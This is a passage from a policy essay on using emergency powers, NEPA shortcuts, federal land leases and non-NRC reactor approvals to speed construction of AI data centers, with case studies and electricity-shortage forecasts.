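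The substitute process gave the neighbors some benefit by requiring the Air Force to assess the noise and possible changes to its schedule, and to take public comments. Freedman accepted that the night flights caused serious disturbance and warned that he would "not hesitate" to use his powers to protect the residents if the flights continued past the summer.

The Navy's claim of an emergency was less convincing, because it had planned its exercises long in advance. Off southern California, it trained crews to use powerful sonar to find submarines, and environmental groups said the sonar injured whales and dolphins. In 2007 the Navy wrote a short assessment instead of a full impact statement, although its own models predicted 274 disturbances of beaked whales a year. A district judge found that the Navy had probably violated NEPA and, in January 2008, imposed six restrictions on its use of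 the sonar. The Navy turned to the council, which approved alternative arrangements within days, reasoning that the judge's order had created an emergency.

The lower courts doubted that the council's emergency action was legal. They reasoned that an emergency has to be unforeseen, and that the Navy's problem came from its own failure to do an adequate study (Lazarus 2009, *When a Loss Is Almost a Victory*). In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had appealed. It held that the need for realistic training plainly outweighed the plaintiffs' interests, and did not decide whether the council's action was valid. Lazarus infers from the justices' questions at the hearing that they avoided the issue partly because they doubted the council's authority.

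*Winter* helps a government that wants to build quickly. According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, the plaintiffs' underlying claim was that the Navy had to write an impact statement, not that it had to stop training. A court can therefore find a NEPA violation and still let the activity continue if stopping it would endanger national security. But the other four restrictions stayed in force, so the lawsuit still changed how the Navy trained.

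If a future court adopts the lower courts' definition, agencies will struggle to justify calling AI's electricity demand an emergency under NEPA, because utilities and officials have forecast that demand for years. A sudden equipment failure would be easier to defend as an emergency.

### Border barriers built without the usual laws

A 2005 law lets the homeland security secretary waive any legal requirement, without a declared emergency, in order to build border barriers quickly. Opponents of a waiver can raise only constitutional claims, must sue within 60 days, and can appeal only to the Supreme Court, which has repeatedly declined to hear these appeals. Section 2808, the military construction power that Trump used for the border wall, also let the defense secretary disregard other laws.

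The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reviewed the construction in *Southwest Border* (2023). The report covers about 458 miles of barrier that contractors installed between January 2017 and January 2021. Most of it replaced older barriers, and 62 percent was on federal land. The agencies had waived NEPA, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and laws protecting historic sites, among others.

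GAO recorded several kinds of damage:

- At Monument Hill in Arizona, contractors widening a patrol road used explosives on a site that holds the remains of Apache and O'odham ancestors.
- Near Quitobaquito Springs, they destroyed a burial site that the Tohono O'odham Nation had tried to protect.
- In a wildlife refuge, a well that used to flow naturally now needs pumps. A federal study linked the loss of pressure partly to water that contractors had used for construction.
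- In Organ Pipe Cactus National Monument, they raised a road by as much as eight feet in places, and it now holds back floodwater like a dam.

These are examples rather than a measure of the total harm, because GAO spoke to officials from only two tribes and to five outside experts and organizations. One forest official also reported less trash and less trampled vegetation after the barrier went up. Some of the damage came from the way the work ended. When President Biden paused construction in January 2021, contractors left drains unfinished on unstable slopes and stopped watering transplanted cacti, about half of which died in some places.

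The agencies carried out their own environmental assessments, although the waivers exempted them from doing so. Customs and Border Protection, the agency in charge of most of the projects, gave outsiders at least two months to comment on the four of its projects that GAO reviewed. But its maps sometimes didn't show how high the barrier would be or whether it would have lights. At Otay Mountain in California, an Army Corps of Engineers report recommended a more thorough survey before anyone moved earth, but the Corps never did one. Because of the waivers, opponents could not ask a judge to enforce the duty under NEPA to study the site properly.

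### Interior's two-week and four-week studies

On April 23, 2025, the Interior Department announced emergency procedures for energy projects. It would finish an environmental assessment in about 14 days and an environmental impact statement in about 28. Companies can apply if their project fits the definition of energy in Trump's emergency order, which leaves out wind and solar.

Most of the time saved comes from cutting public participation. Interior does not seek comments on an environmental assessment, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. E&E News' *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month* reported that officials may allow about 10 days for comments on an impact statement, compared with the usual 45 for a draft. The council also agreed that Interior could skip the draft statement and the normal waiting period before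 a final decision. But the Department of the Interior (2025) has said that other federal, state and local laws still apply.

The first project was the Velvet-Wood uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, idle since the 1980s. Interior announced the review on May 12, 2025, and approved the mine 11 days later, on May 23. It published no draft, took no public comments and gave nearby tribes one week to respond. The tribes raised concerns about water pollution, cultural sites and trucks carrying uranium. The final assessment lists those concerns, but Kranz found no explanation of whether or how officials had addressed them.

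Interior could argue that a quick review suited this mine because the company planned to use existing tunnels and disturb only about three acres of new surface. E&E News' *An 11-day NEPA review* also notes that the company's plan updated one first filed in 1981. The urgency is harder to defend. The owner had held the mine since 2015 but made no firm plans to reopen it before 2025, and construction began in November, more than five months after the approval. Interior could have taken comments for 30 days without delaying construction, unless other preparations depended on the federal decision.

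In July, the Interior Department approved the expansion of a Utah terminal where trucks transfer waxy crude oil to trains, raising its capacity from 20,000 to 100,000 barrels a day. The department published its environmental assessment and the decision on the same day, even though the assessment described consultation with tribes as "ongoing".

Officials took 28 days, from August 12 to September 9, 2025, to complete a full impact statement for expanding the Black Butte coal mine in Wyoming. The expansion covers more than 9 million tons of federal coal. Officials accepted comments on what the study should include but published no draft, so nobody outside the government could correct the analysis before it became final. The lack of a draft matters more at Black Butte than at Velvet-Wood because agencies write impact statements for projects they expect to do significant harm.

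The council approved a similar arrangement for the Energy Department in August 2025, one day after the department requested it. The arrangement covers certain energy projects, which might include a power plant serving a data center. The department must finish an impact statement within 28 days and expects to give the public about 10 business days to comment.

Kranz identifies a weakness in Interior's legal position. The department's own rule allows alternative arrangements only for actions needed to control the immediate impacts of an emergency. Agencies had used such rules case by case, for instance to round up wild horses after a fire destroyed their habitat. Interior offers a standing procedure to any eligible company that asks, even for a mine whose output is months or years away. As of January 2026, no court had ruled on the procedures. If judges follow *Valley Citizens*, they will defer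 to Interior on whether an emergency exists, but they may still expect specific reasons why a particular mine could not wait.

### How *Seven County* helped every developer

Six days after Interior approved Velvet-Wood, the Supreme Court made NEPA lawsuits harder to win for all projects, whether or not there is an emergency. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry waxy crude out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal rail regulator had approved the railway after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit overturned the approval in 2023 because it found, among other faults, that the regulator had not fully studied the extra oil drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

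The Supreme Court reversed that decision on May 29, 2025, by 8 votes to 0, with three justices agreeing for narrower reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges must give agencies substantial deference on what to study and in how much detail. Agencies do not have to examine the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. A flawed study is grounds for overturning an approval only if there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after a better study.

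If the Army Corps reviews a wetlands permit for an AI campus, *Seven County* makes it legally safer to leave out the gas wells that will supply the campus's turbines. Neighbors who convince a court that the study has a gap may still fail to stop construction.

*Seven County* also weakens the case for emergency procedures, because an agency can now write a shorter ordinary study with less fear of losing in court. An emergency procedure saves more time, but the agency must also defend its claim that an emergency exists. Judges may be less willing to defer to an 11-day assessment than to 3,600 pages of analysis.

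### Correcting mistakes, and what review added

Officials found it easier to change how people used a site than to undo what they had built or destroyed there. The Air Force could stop flying at night and the Navy could turn down its sonar, but nobody could restore Monument Hill or move 4,200 people back to Poletown. Likewise, a regulator could limit the hours a data center's generators run years after it opened, but could do much less about a drained aquifer or a badly chosen site.

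Someone must also pay for the repairs and take responsibility for them. In 2023, GAO recommended that Customs and Border Protection and Interior agree on a joint plan, with costs and deadlines, for repairing the damage at the border. According to GAO, Interior had not given final approval as of August 2026, more than five years after construction paused. In spring 2026, Customs and Border Protection did approve a document on the lessons of its earlier assessments.

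Some earlier emergency arrangements included plans for later correction. After Hurricane Michael wrecked its F-22 pilot training base in Florida in 2018, the Air Force moved the training to another base. The council required an assessment within 30 days, a public comment period, monitoring with published results, and a full impact statement before any permanent move. The council's summary of Interior's 2025 arrangements mentions no monitoring or later study.

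The Alaska pipeline is the best evidence that review can improve a project. The lawsuit and the study gave geologists time to show that the original design would fail in permafrost. The companies might have discovered this themselves, but probably only after burying some of the pipe.

Border officials sometimes got similar benefits without a NEPA study by asking people who knew the land. After federal wildlife officials commented on a floodwall in Texas, the builders added ramps so that tortoises could escape high water. In Arizona, the Army Corps met with the Tohono O'odham Nation and changed a barrier's foundation to protect a burial site. These examples suggest that much of the value of review comes from consulting knowledgeable outsiders, which Interior's procedures cut most.

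But agencies can ignore what they hear, with or without NEPA. The nation's chairman suggested adding sensors or lights to the old barrier at Monument Hill instead of replacing it, and border officials refused. NEPA would have required them to consider reasonable alternatives but not to choose one. In Alaska, the 1972 impact statement discussed the risk of tanker spills, yet Congress did not require double hulls on oil tankers until 1990, the year after the single-hulled *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil.

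## Data centers on federal land and the conditions a lease can carry

A developer who builds on federal land needs consent from a federal agency instead of a county, and usually a NEPA study as well. This can still save time, because county officials often face neighbors who oppose the data center, while agency heads work for a president who wants it built. SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a digest for environmental journalists, describes the administration's aims as speeding up AI development and overcoming "growing local opposition".

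A private company operating on federal land must still follow some state laws. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 against a company that mined limestone in a national forest and argued that it needed no state permit. The Court assumed that federal law displaced the state's land-use planning there, but held that the state could still regulate the mine's environmental effects. A data center on a military base or a former nuclear site is in a similar position, so its developer still needs state air and water permits.

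As a landlord, the agency can ask for things that no permitting official can, such as a safety test of an AI model. The statute that lets the Energy Department lease land at closed facilities allows any terms the secretary considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest.

### The terms in Biden's order

President Biden tried to use that power six days before he left office. In Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build data centers capable of training frontier models. Companies would compete for the sites and describe the training they planned to do there. The winners could own their buildings but would have to accept a list of lease terms.

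The departments were to include a lease term to guard against theft. It would require "adherence to technical standards and guidelines for cyber, supply-chain, and physical security" to protect property at the site, "including AI model weights". The Commerce Department would choose these standards with help from its AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the government.

Under another condition, companies that owned or operated a frontier data center on the land would have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations on AI models". The stated purpose was to assess "the national-security or other significant risks of those models". The condition covered any model that a company developed, ran or stored at the site, including models it never released.

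These terms were weaker than a licensing requirement. A memorandum commits a company to cooperate with evaluators, but Biden did not require a model to pass any test, and he did not say that a bad result would stop training or release. The departments could also leave out a term if they decided it did not serve national defense, national security or the public interest.

Some of the other security terms were stricter. The Defense Department had a year to write regulations, with penalties, for protecting computing hardware at its sites. The Energy Department was to impose nearly the same rules as far as the law allowed. Tenants would have to report who was financing the data center and the models in it, and exclude investors whom either secretary considered a security risk. They would also take part in "regularly recurring assessments" of their models' implications for national security.

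Biden also wanted to build quickly. He set a goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025 and having the data centers at full capacity by the end of 2027, and he told agencies to look for new categorical exclusions. But tenants would have to supply their data centers with new clean power that matched their use hour by hour, pay for the environmental reviews and transmission lines, and pay market value for the land.

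### What Trump put in its place

President Trump left Biden's order in force for six months, then revoked it on July 23, 2025, about three weeks after the deadline for choosing winners. He did so through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025).

Trump's order gives federal help to "qualifying projects". A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts for AI, so practically every such project qualifies under the electricity test. The other tests matter more for projects that supply data centers, such as chip factories or gas plants.

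| Subject | Executive Order 14141 (Biden) | Executive Order 14318 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | Those able to train a model near the state of the art | Those needing more than 100 megawatts for AI |
| Model weights | Tenants follow federal security standards | No term |
| Model evaluations | Tenants agree to cooperate with the AI Safety Institute | No term |
| Investors | Tenants report them and exclude those who pose a security risk | No term |
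| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | Gas, coal, nuclear, geothermal and other steady sources |
| Money | Tenants pay all costs, including market rent | Possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Environmental review | A general study first, then shorter site reviews and new exclusions | New exclusions, and a presumption that limited federal aid needs no study |
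| Land | Competition for selected sites | Sites offered under existing leasing laws |

Biden's order instructed officials to include the model terms in leases, so they would have needed a reason to leave them out. Since Trump revoked that order, a lease will include the terms only if someone decides to add them. Secretary Wright could still require a tenant to protect its model weights or submit to evaluations, because the Energy Department's leasing statute is unchanged.

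### Shorter reviews for qualifying projects

Trump gave agencies ten days to identify existing categorical exclusions that could help qualifying projects. He also told the Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones, for actions that "normally do not have a significant effect on the human environment". NEPA sets that condition, so he could not remove it by order. An agency could defend an exclusion for laying fiber-optic cable along a road much more easily than one for a campus that draws a gigawatt and has its own gas plant.

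The order also tells agencies to presume that a grant or loan worth less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a NEPA study. Congress set a lower limit for grants, a tenth of the cost, when it exempted subsidized chip factories in 2024. The president can tell agencies how to read NEPA, but a judge could still look at how much control an agency actually had over a project, whatever share of the cost it covered.

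The presumption does little to help developers on federal land, because the government decides whether to grant the lease even if it contributes no money. They still need an exclusion, a study or an emergency procedure.

Two later changes make parts of a campus easier to approve. In January 2026, the Army Corps of Engineers added data centers to the examples of commercial building covered by a nationwide permit that lets developers fill up to half an acre of wetland or stream. In February, the Energy Department adopted a categorical exclusion for building and operating advanced nuclear reactors whose design and site meet its conditions for safety and waste.

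### What the government has leased so far

The largest project is at the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio. The Energy Department announced it in March 2026, and SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing it. In August, OpenAI agreed to rent most of the campus (Forster (2026), *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). The lease is for 20 years (Law360, *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*). Running all year at its reported size of 10 gigawatts (Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*), the campus would use about half as much electricity as all American data centers used in 2023. Construction should take six years (Shillcock (2026), *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). In October, an assistant energy secretary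 was still promoting the project around Ohio, along with a $33 billion energy investment (Steffen (2026), *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

The most detailed published terms for Portsmouth are in a proposed agreement between Pike County and SB Energy, which the county released on November 18 for residents to comment on (Pike County, 2026). The company would pay $1.5 billion to the county, schools and other local bodies if it built all 17 planned data center buildings. In return, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. Of the $1.5 billion, $120 million would be due by September 2029 whether or not any building was operating. The county's taxes therefore give it some bargaining power even at a federal site, but it is bargaining over money and jobs.

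A second former enrichment plant, at Paducah, Kentucky, followed in July. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) names Brookfield, an investment firm, as the developer of a 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra Energy would power it with 2 gigawatts of new gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The companies expect to spend more than $100 billion of private money and finish in 2031. Kentucky's utility commission must still approve the power supply agreement, so the project remains subject to state electricity regulation.

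Developers at these sites will work beside a long cleanup. The department expects to finish decontaminating Paducah in 2065, at a cost of about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The work includes treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater. In July, the department also chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which once made materials for nuclear weapons.

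Not every offer of federal land has led to a lease. In October 2025, the department asked for proposals for two parcels at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of them partly inside a national historical park. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds, August 2026) reports that companies responded, but officials turned them down for now to focus on finalizing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases. The two counties around Oak Ridge were adopting two-year moratoriums on data centers, though these don't apply inside the city.

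In Kentucky, by contrast, Representative Andy Barr said that local and state officials strongly supported the Paducah project. The department's early choices are therefore only weak evidence that it uses federal land to override local opposition. A lease in a county that had refused a data center would be clearer evidence.

The military is offering land too. The Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres at five bases in October 2025, and the Army opened nine bases to data center developers in November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, reports that developers on the Army bases must generate their own power and be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

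The Army's requirement shows that federal agencies set demanding conditions when they want something from a tenant. The Energy Department's Paducah announcement covers power, jobs and electricity prices, but it mentions no condition on securing model weights or evaluating models. The lease may still include one, since an agency might leave security terms out of a press release, but residents and outside researchers cannot check a condition that has not been published.

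Portsmouth also shows a gap in Biden's approach. His terms applied to companies that signed contracts with the Defense or Energy Department. If the Energy Department leases the land to SB Energy and SB Energy rents the buildings to OpenAI, then OpenAI, which develops the models, may have no contract with the government. To bind OpenAI, officials would have had to require SB Energy to pass the terms on to its tenant.

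OpenAI's lease from SB Energy also helps preserve state oversight of AI models. Because the lease is a private contract, it would not trigger the exception in California's SB 53 for conflicting federal contracts.

### Reactors without a license from the nuclear regulator

Both presidents' orders treated nuclear power as a way to supply AI data centers. Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to list ten high-priority sites for reactors that could serve data centers by 2035. Trump went further and changed who approves the reactors.

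The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, but the Atomic Energy Act allows the Energy Department to authorize reactors that a contractor runs on its behalf, and the military to operate its own. On May 23, 2025, Trump signed orders that use both exceptions. In Executive Order 14299, he told the Energy Department to approve privately funded reactors on its land for purposes that include powering AI infrastructure, and set a goal of having the first one running within 30 months. He also told the Army to have a reactor operating at a domestic base by September 30, 2028.

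The same day, he signed Executive Order 14301, which created a pilot program for test reactors outside the national laboratories. The goal was for at least three reactors to sustain a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. The department selected 11 projects in August 2025. One of the companies, Aalo Atomics, chose a site at Idaho National Laboratory and planned to put an experimental data center next to its reactor. The Army's Janus program is mainly meant to power bases, where private companies would own and run small reactors under Army regulation.

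The safety objection is that the Energy Department both promotes and regulates the pilot reactors, and is working to a deadline chosen to match a national holiday. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 because the old Atomic Energy Commission had the same two roles. In January 2026, NPR reported that the department had rewritten its internal safety and security orders for these reactors and shared them with the companies but not the public. The new orders were about a third as long as the old ones, loosened protections for groundwater, and raised the radiation dose a worker could receive before the department had to investigate. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has argued that the administration is dismantling the system that prevented another accident like Three Mile Island.

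Supporters reply that the department has authorized its own reactors for decades, and that the new ones are small and contain much less fuel than a conventional plant. They also say companies need test results to show a regulator that a new design is safe. The department says it cut unnecessary rules without lowering safety.

This reply is convincing for a small test reactor at a remote federal laboratory, but a small reactor can still kill people. In January 1961, an Army reactor called SL-1 exploded in the Idaho desert after an operator pulled a control rod too far out by hand, killing all three men on duty. The design was also at fault, because moving that one rod was enough to start a runaway reaction. The remote site kept the public largely safe, but a reactor beside a data center with hundreds of employees would not have the same protection.

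The law may also limit the Energy Department's authority to approve reactors. Under the 1974 act, a demonstration reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if it supplies a utility's system or is meant to prove that a design is suitable for commercial use. Trump's pilot order describes its reactors as research. That fits a short experiment but would be hard to apply to a reactor that sold power to a company's data center for 20 years. A developer might do better to seek a license from the commission, which Trump has ordered to decide on new reactors within 18 months.

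### Which of these steps need an emergency

Almost none of the federal measures for building AI infrastructure rely on emergency powers. Neither order on data centers cites an emergency statute. The Energy Department can lease its land under the Atomic Energy Act and its own property laws, and the Army can lease land under section 2667 of title 10, an ordinary statute for military property not currently needed. Agencies create categorical exclusions under NEPA, and the Energy Department and the Army approve reactors under the Atomic Energy Act.

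Emergency powers could still help with the power supply. The Energy Department might use its 28-day procedure to study a gas plant for a campus, or draw on Defense Production Act money for transformers. Wright could also use a 202(c) order to keep a nearby old coal plant open. But if Trump let the energy emergency lapse in January 2027, or a court struck it down, the department could still sign its leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.

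### When a state stops issuing permits

Oregon has restricted data centers both as a landowner and as a regulator. In September 2026, Governor Tina Kotek told state agencies to pause leases, sales and rights-of-way for data centers on state property until July 1, 2027 (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*). On October 9, she told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers, also until July. Most large data centers could not be built without these permits, on public or private land, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Kotek said she wanted to give an advisory committee time to finish its work and the legislature time to consider new laws in 2027. Amazon, which has more than a dozen large data centers in eastern Oregon, complained that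 she had acted abruptly and without consulting the people affected.

Oregon's pause covers permits under both federal and state law, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). It can cover permits under federal law because the state's regulator issues most Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act permits in Oregon. That role also gives the federal government its best legal argument against the pause, since a state that runs a federal program has to follow federal rules.

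Those rules work slowly. The Clean Air Act gives a regulator a year to decide on a complete application to build a major new source of pollution, and 18 months to decide on an operating permit. Kotek's pause lasts less than nine months, so a company that applied when the pause began might still get a decision on time. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that Oregon was failing to run its operating permit program, the agency could impose sanctions and take over the program, but that could take two years.

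Building on federal land would not avoid state and local air regulation, even in Oregon, where the federal government owns about half the land. Under Biden's order, state and local air regulators were expected to have jurisdiction over the sites it offered. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a federal agency's own source of pollution, normally for up to a year, if he finds that the exemption is in the "paramount interest" of the country. A private company's gas plant on leased land would not easily qualify for that exemption.

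The energy emergency does not let the president override the pause. The Clean Air Act allows parts of a state's air pollution plan to be suspended during an energy emergency, but the governor, in this case Kotek, must first request it. A 202(c) order cannot give a developer a permit to build a data center either. Congress could override the state, as it did for border barriers, but it has not done so for data centers.

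The EPA has not tried to replace state rules with its own either. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said in June 2026 that the agency would not set nationwide standards for data centers (Guillén, *EPA won't set nationwide standards for data centers*, 2026). The agency has proposed a change that could make it harder for the public to learn about planned data centers and comment on them, according to PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* (2026). If the EPA finalizes the rule, states that want more public notice will have to require it under their own laws.

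Local governments have brought the main challenge to Kotek so far. On November 11, Umatilla County and the city of Umatilla, which had declared its own emergency over the pause, asked a state court to order the regulator to resume processing applications. OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026) reports that they argue Kotek imposed a "categorical suspension" without changing the regulator's rules, which require it to judge each application on its merits. They also say the pause threatens more than $1.2 billion in private investment under negotiation. The regulator says it keeps working on draft permits until they are ready for public comment, so the pause may delay some projects by only a few months.

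The local governments have a weaker record on informing the public. Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit that wants a three-year moratorium, found that the city, the county and seven other local governments had signed nondisclosure agreements with Amazon. In a 2017 email, an Amazon representative declined to give wastewater data to the nearby city of Hermiston unless the city signed one. Residents who want to know what a data center discharges may therefore depend on the state permits that Kotek has paused.

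A longer pause would be easier to challenge under federal law. In October 2026, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium on data centers, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. If Virginia stopped processing air permits for that long, it would miss both Clean Air Act deadlines, and developers could ask a court to order a decision. But a state that banned data centers through its own land-use law would not need to withhold a federal permit, and the Clean Air Act does not require any state to allow a data center on private land.

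## The case for treating the buildout as an emergency

A nine-month pause on permits matters much more if an AI developer has only two or three years to build, and supporters of emergency powers start from that time pressure. They argue that AI will soon need more electricity than the grid can supply, that permits and reviews are delaying construction, and that the president can remove those delays in time. They also say that building quickly would protect safety, because otherwise China could take the lead in AI or American developers could move abroad, and the most powerful models might end up with weaker safeguards.

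These claims don't all depend on one another. A real danger of blackouts would justify urgent action on its own, and competition with China might too.

### How short electricity is

The most alarming official forecast is in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025), which Trump requested in his April 2025 order on power plants. The department's analysts simulated the 2030 grid hour by hour, using weather from 12 years. They assumed that data centers would need another 50 gigawatts and other customers another 51, and that companies would close 104 gigawatts of old plants and finish only the 209 gigawatts of new projects that were furthest along. On average, some demand went unmet in 818 hours of the year, compared with 8 on the current grid. The department called this a hundredfold increase in the risk of outages.

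The department did not expect 818 hours of blackouts. The analysts explained in the methods chapter that grid operators would stop demand from growing before it endangered the system. They wrote that the unmet demand "represents the unrealizable AI and data center load growth", meaning data centers that the grid could not serve. The forecast is therefore much more about how much AI the country could run than about how often households would lose power.

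The analysts also ran the simulation with every old plant still open. The hours of unmet demand fell to 270, so keeping the plants would prevent about two-thirds of the increase. That supports the idea behind Wright's coal plant orders, if the department's assumptions are right.

Several outside experts disputed the assumptions in the Department of Energy's report. Utility Dive reported that Kent Chandler, a former chair of Kentucky's utility commission, called them "near-extreme". In Canary Media's *Critics fear Trump will use flawed DOE report to push pro-coal agenda*, the Princeton energy modeler Wilson Ricks said the department had overestimated closures and severely undercounted new plants. GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on electricity policy, noted that the department expected total demand to grow 15 percent by 2030, while the government's energy statisticians had assumed 6 percent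 in their high-growth case. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, objected that the department had ignored figures from states and grid operators.

The 50 gigawatts assumed for data centers was fairly moderate, since other forecasts for 2030 ranged from 35 to 108. The count of new plants, however, looks much too low. By June 2026, the consulting firm ICF expected 445 gigawatts to come online by 2030, mostly solar and storage (Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*). ICF still found that PJM and Texas had no spare capacity for growth after 2027. In its *Statement on DOE Resource Adequacy Report* (2025), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, agreed with the department's general conclusion but noted differences in data and assumptions.

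Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected AI to need the power even sooner. In *Build AI in America* (2025), it estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. It expected that training a single frontier model would require a 5-gigawatt data center by then, and that the leading developers together would need 20 to 25 gigawatts for training. Four months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had urged the White House to set a target of 50 additional gigawatts by 2027.

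Anthropic would benefit from government help with its power supply, and its estimate is partly a target, because it used forecasts of AI's growth to work out what the United States would need to keep pace. One forecast it cited, from 2023, put the need at only 14 to 19 gigawatts worldwide by 2028, but the more recent ones were at least as high as Anthropic's. One from a national laboratory put the capacity of all American data centers, not just those for AI, at 74 to 132 gigawatts in 2028.

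Anthropic also compared the United States with China, which it said had added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times the American total. The comparison is good evidence that China builds quickly, but it exaggerates the gap in power for AI. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which usually produce less electricity per gigawatt over a year than gas or nuclear plants, and the new capacity serves the whole Chinese economy. The comparison also counts against Trump's energy emergency, which leaves out solar and wind, the two sources China added most.

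NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* forecasts that summer peak demand will grow by 224 gigawatts over the next decade. NERC's ten-year forecast in 2022 was 55 gigawatts. New data centers account for most of the latest figure, Utility Dive reported. John Moura, who directs NERC's assessments, told Switchgear Magazine that the assessment was "not a prediction of failure but an early warning", and that the risks were manageable if companies finished new plants on schedule.

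PJM has the clearest shortage. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. PJM (2026) announced in July that its auction for the year starting June 2028 had fallen 6,831 megawatts, or about 4 percent, short of its reliability requirement. Only about 525 megawatts of the capacity it bought came from new or upgraded plants, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. PJM would still have about 15 percent more capacity than its forecast peak demand, but its target is nearly 21 percent. The thinner reserve would make shortages more likely in extreme weather or when several plants fail together.

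Forecasts for later years are worse. In February 2026, PJM executives warned of a power shortfall of up to 60 gigawatts over the next decade (Bloomberg, *PJM Sees Major Power Shortfall Over Next Decade Amid Data Center Boom*, 2026). A study for Pennsylvania's utility commission found that in the worst case, PJM could have shortages on more than 13 days a year by 2030, while its standard allows one such day in ten years (DiGangi, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*, 2026).

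Near-term forecasts can fall quickly when officials check which proposed data centers are real. Utility Dive reported that in January 2026 PJM cut its forecast for summer 2028 by 4.4 gigawatts but raised its forecast for the following decade. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* explains that PJM now leaves a new project out of its three-year forecast unless the developer has started work or committed money.

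Grid conditions are also better in some other places. The grid gained 58 gigawatts of summer capacity before summer 2026, and the number of areas NERC considered at risk fell from six to four, according to Utility Dive. The outlook has improved for MISO, which runs the grid around the Campbell coal plant, because planned generation is growing faster than demand, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. The D.C. Circuit found that the Energy Department had not shown an emergency there.

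The evidence for a serious power shortage is strong in PJM and Texas and weaker for the country as a whole. Even in those two regions, officials could protect other customers by making new data centers wait to connect or by cutting their power first when supply runs short. The shortage would then mainly slow the growth of AI, which would be an emergency only if slower growth did great harm.

### What is holding up new power plants

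Anthropic mainly blamed permits and other approvals. It reported that connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, and that new transmission lines have taken an average of more than ten years. It described state and local zoning as one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. But it also acknowledged shortages of electricians, and waits of about three years for American-made transformers and circuit breakers.

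PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), which investigated the shortfall in an earlier auction, gave more weight to equipment delays. It found that the wait for gas turbines and large transformers had grown from 18 months to three or four years. Projects totaling about 57 gigawatts had finished PJM's studies and had at least been offered connection agreements, but many had stalled for reasons outside PJM's control. Since 2020, developers had canceled agreements for another 24 gigawatts, more than half of it gas.

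PJM has a reason to emphasize equipment, since critics have long blamed its slow connection studies. It acknowledged that a plant due to open by June 2027 had probably needed to apply between 2015 and 2021. It says new applications will take one or two years, but it only began accepting them under the new process in 2026. Still, a slow queue cannot explain why so many projects that have already left it remain unbuilt.

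Environmental review is probably a smaller cause. Impact statements finished from 2010 through 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the Council on Environmental Quality, but Congress has since set a two-year limit, and many gas plants on private land never needed a federal study. In PJM's records, permitting of every kind accounts for 29 percent of the reasons for changes to construction milestones since 2023, though this counts reasons rather than months of delay. The figure includes state and local permits, so NEPA's share must be lower.

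Local opposition stops some projects. PJM cites a finding by Columbia University's Sabin Center that developers cancel at least 30 percent of large wind and solar projects while seeking a site, largely because of local restrictions and resistance. Trump's emergency does little about this, because it covers neither county zoning nor wind and solar projects.

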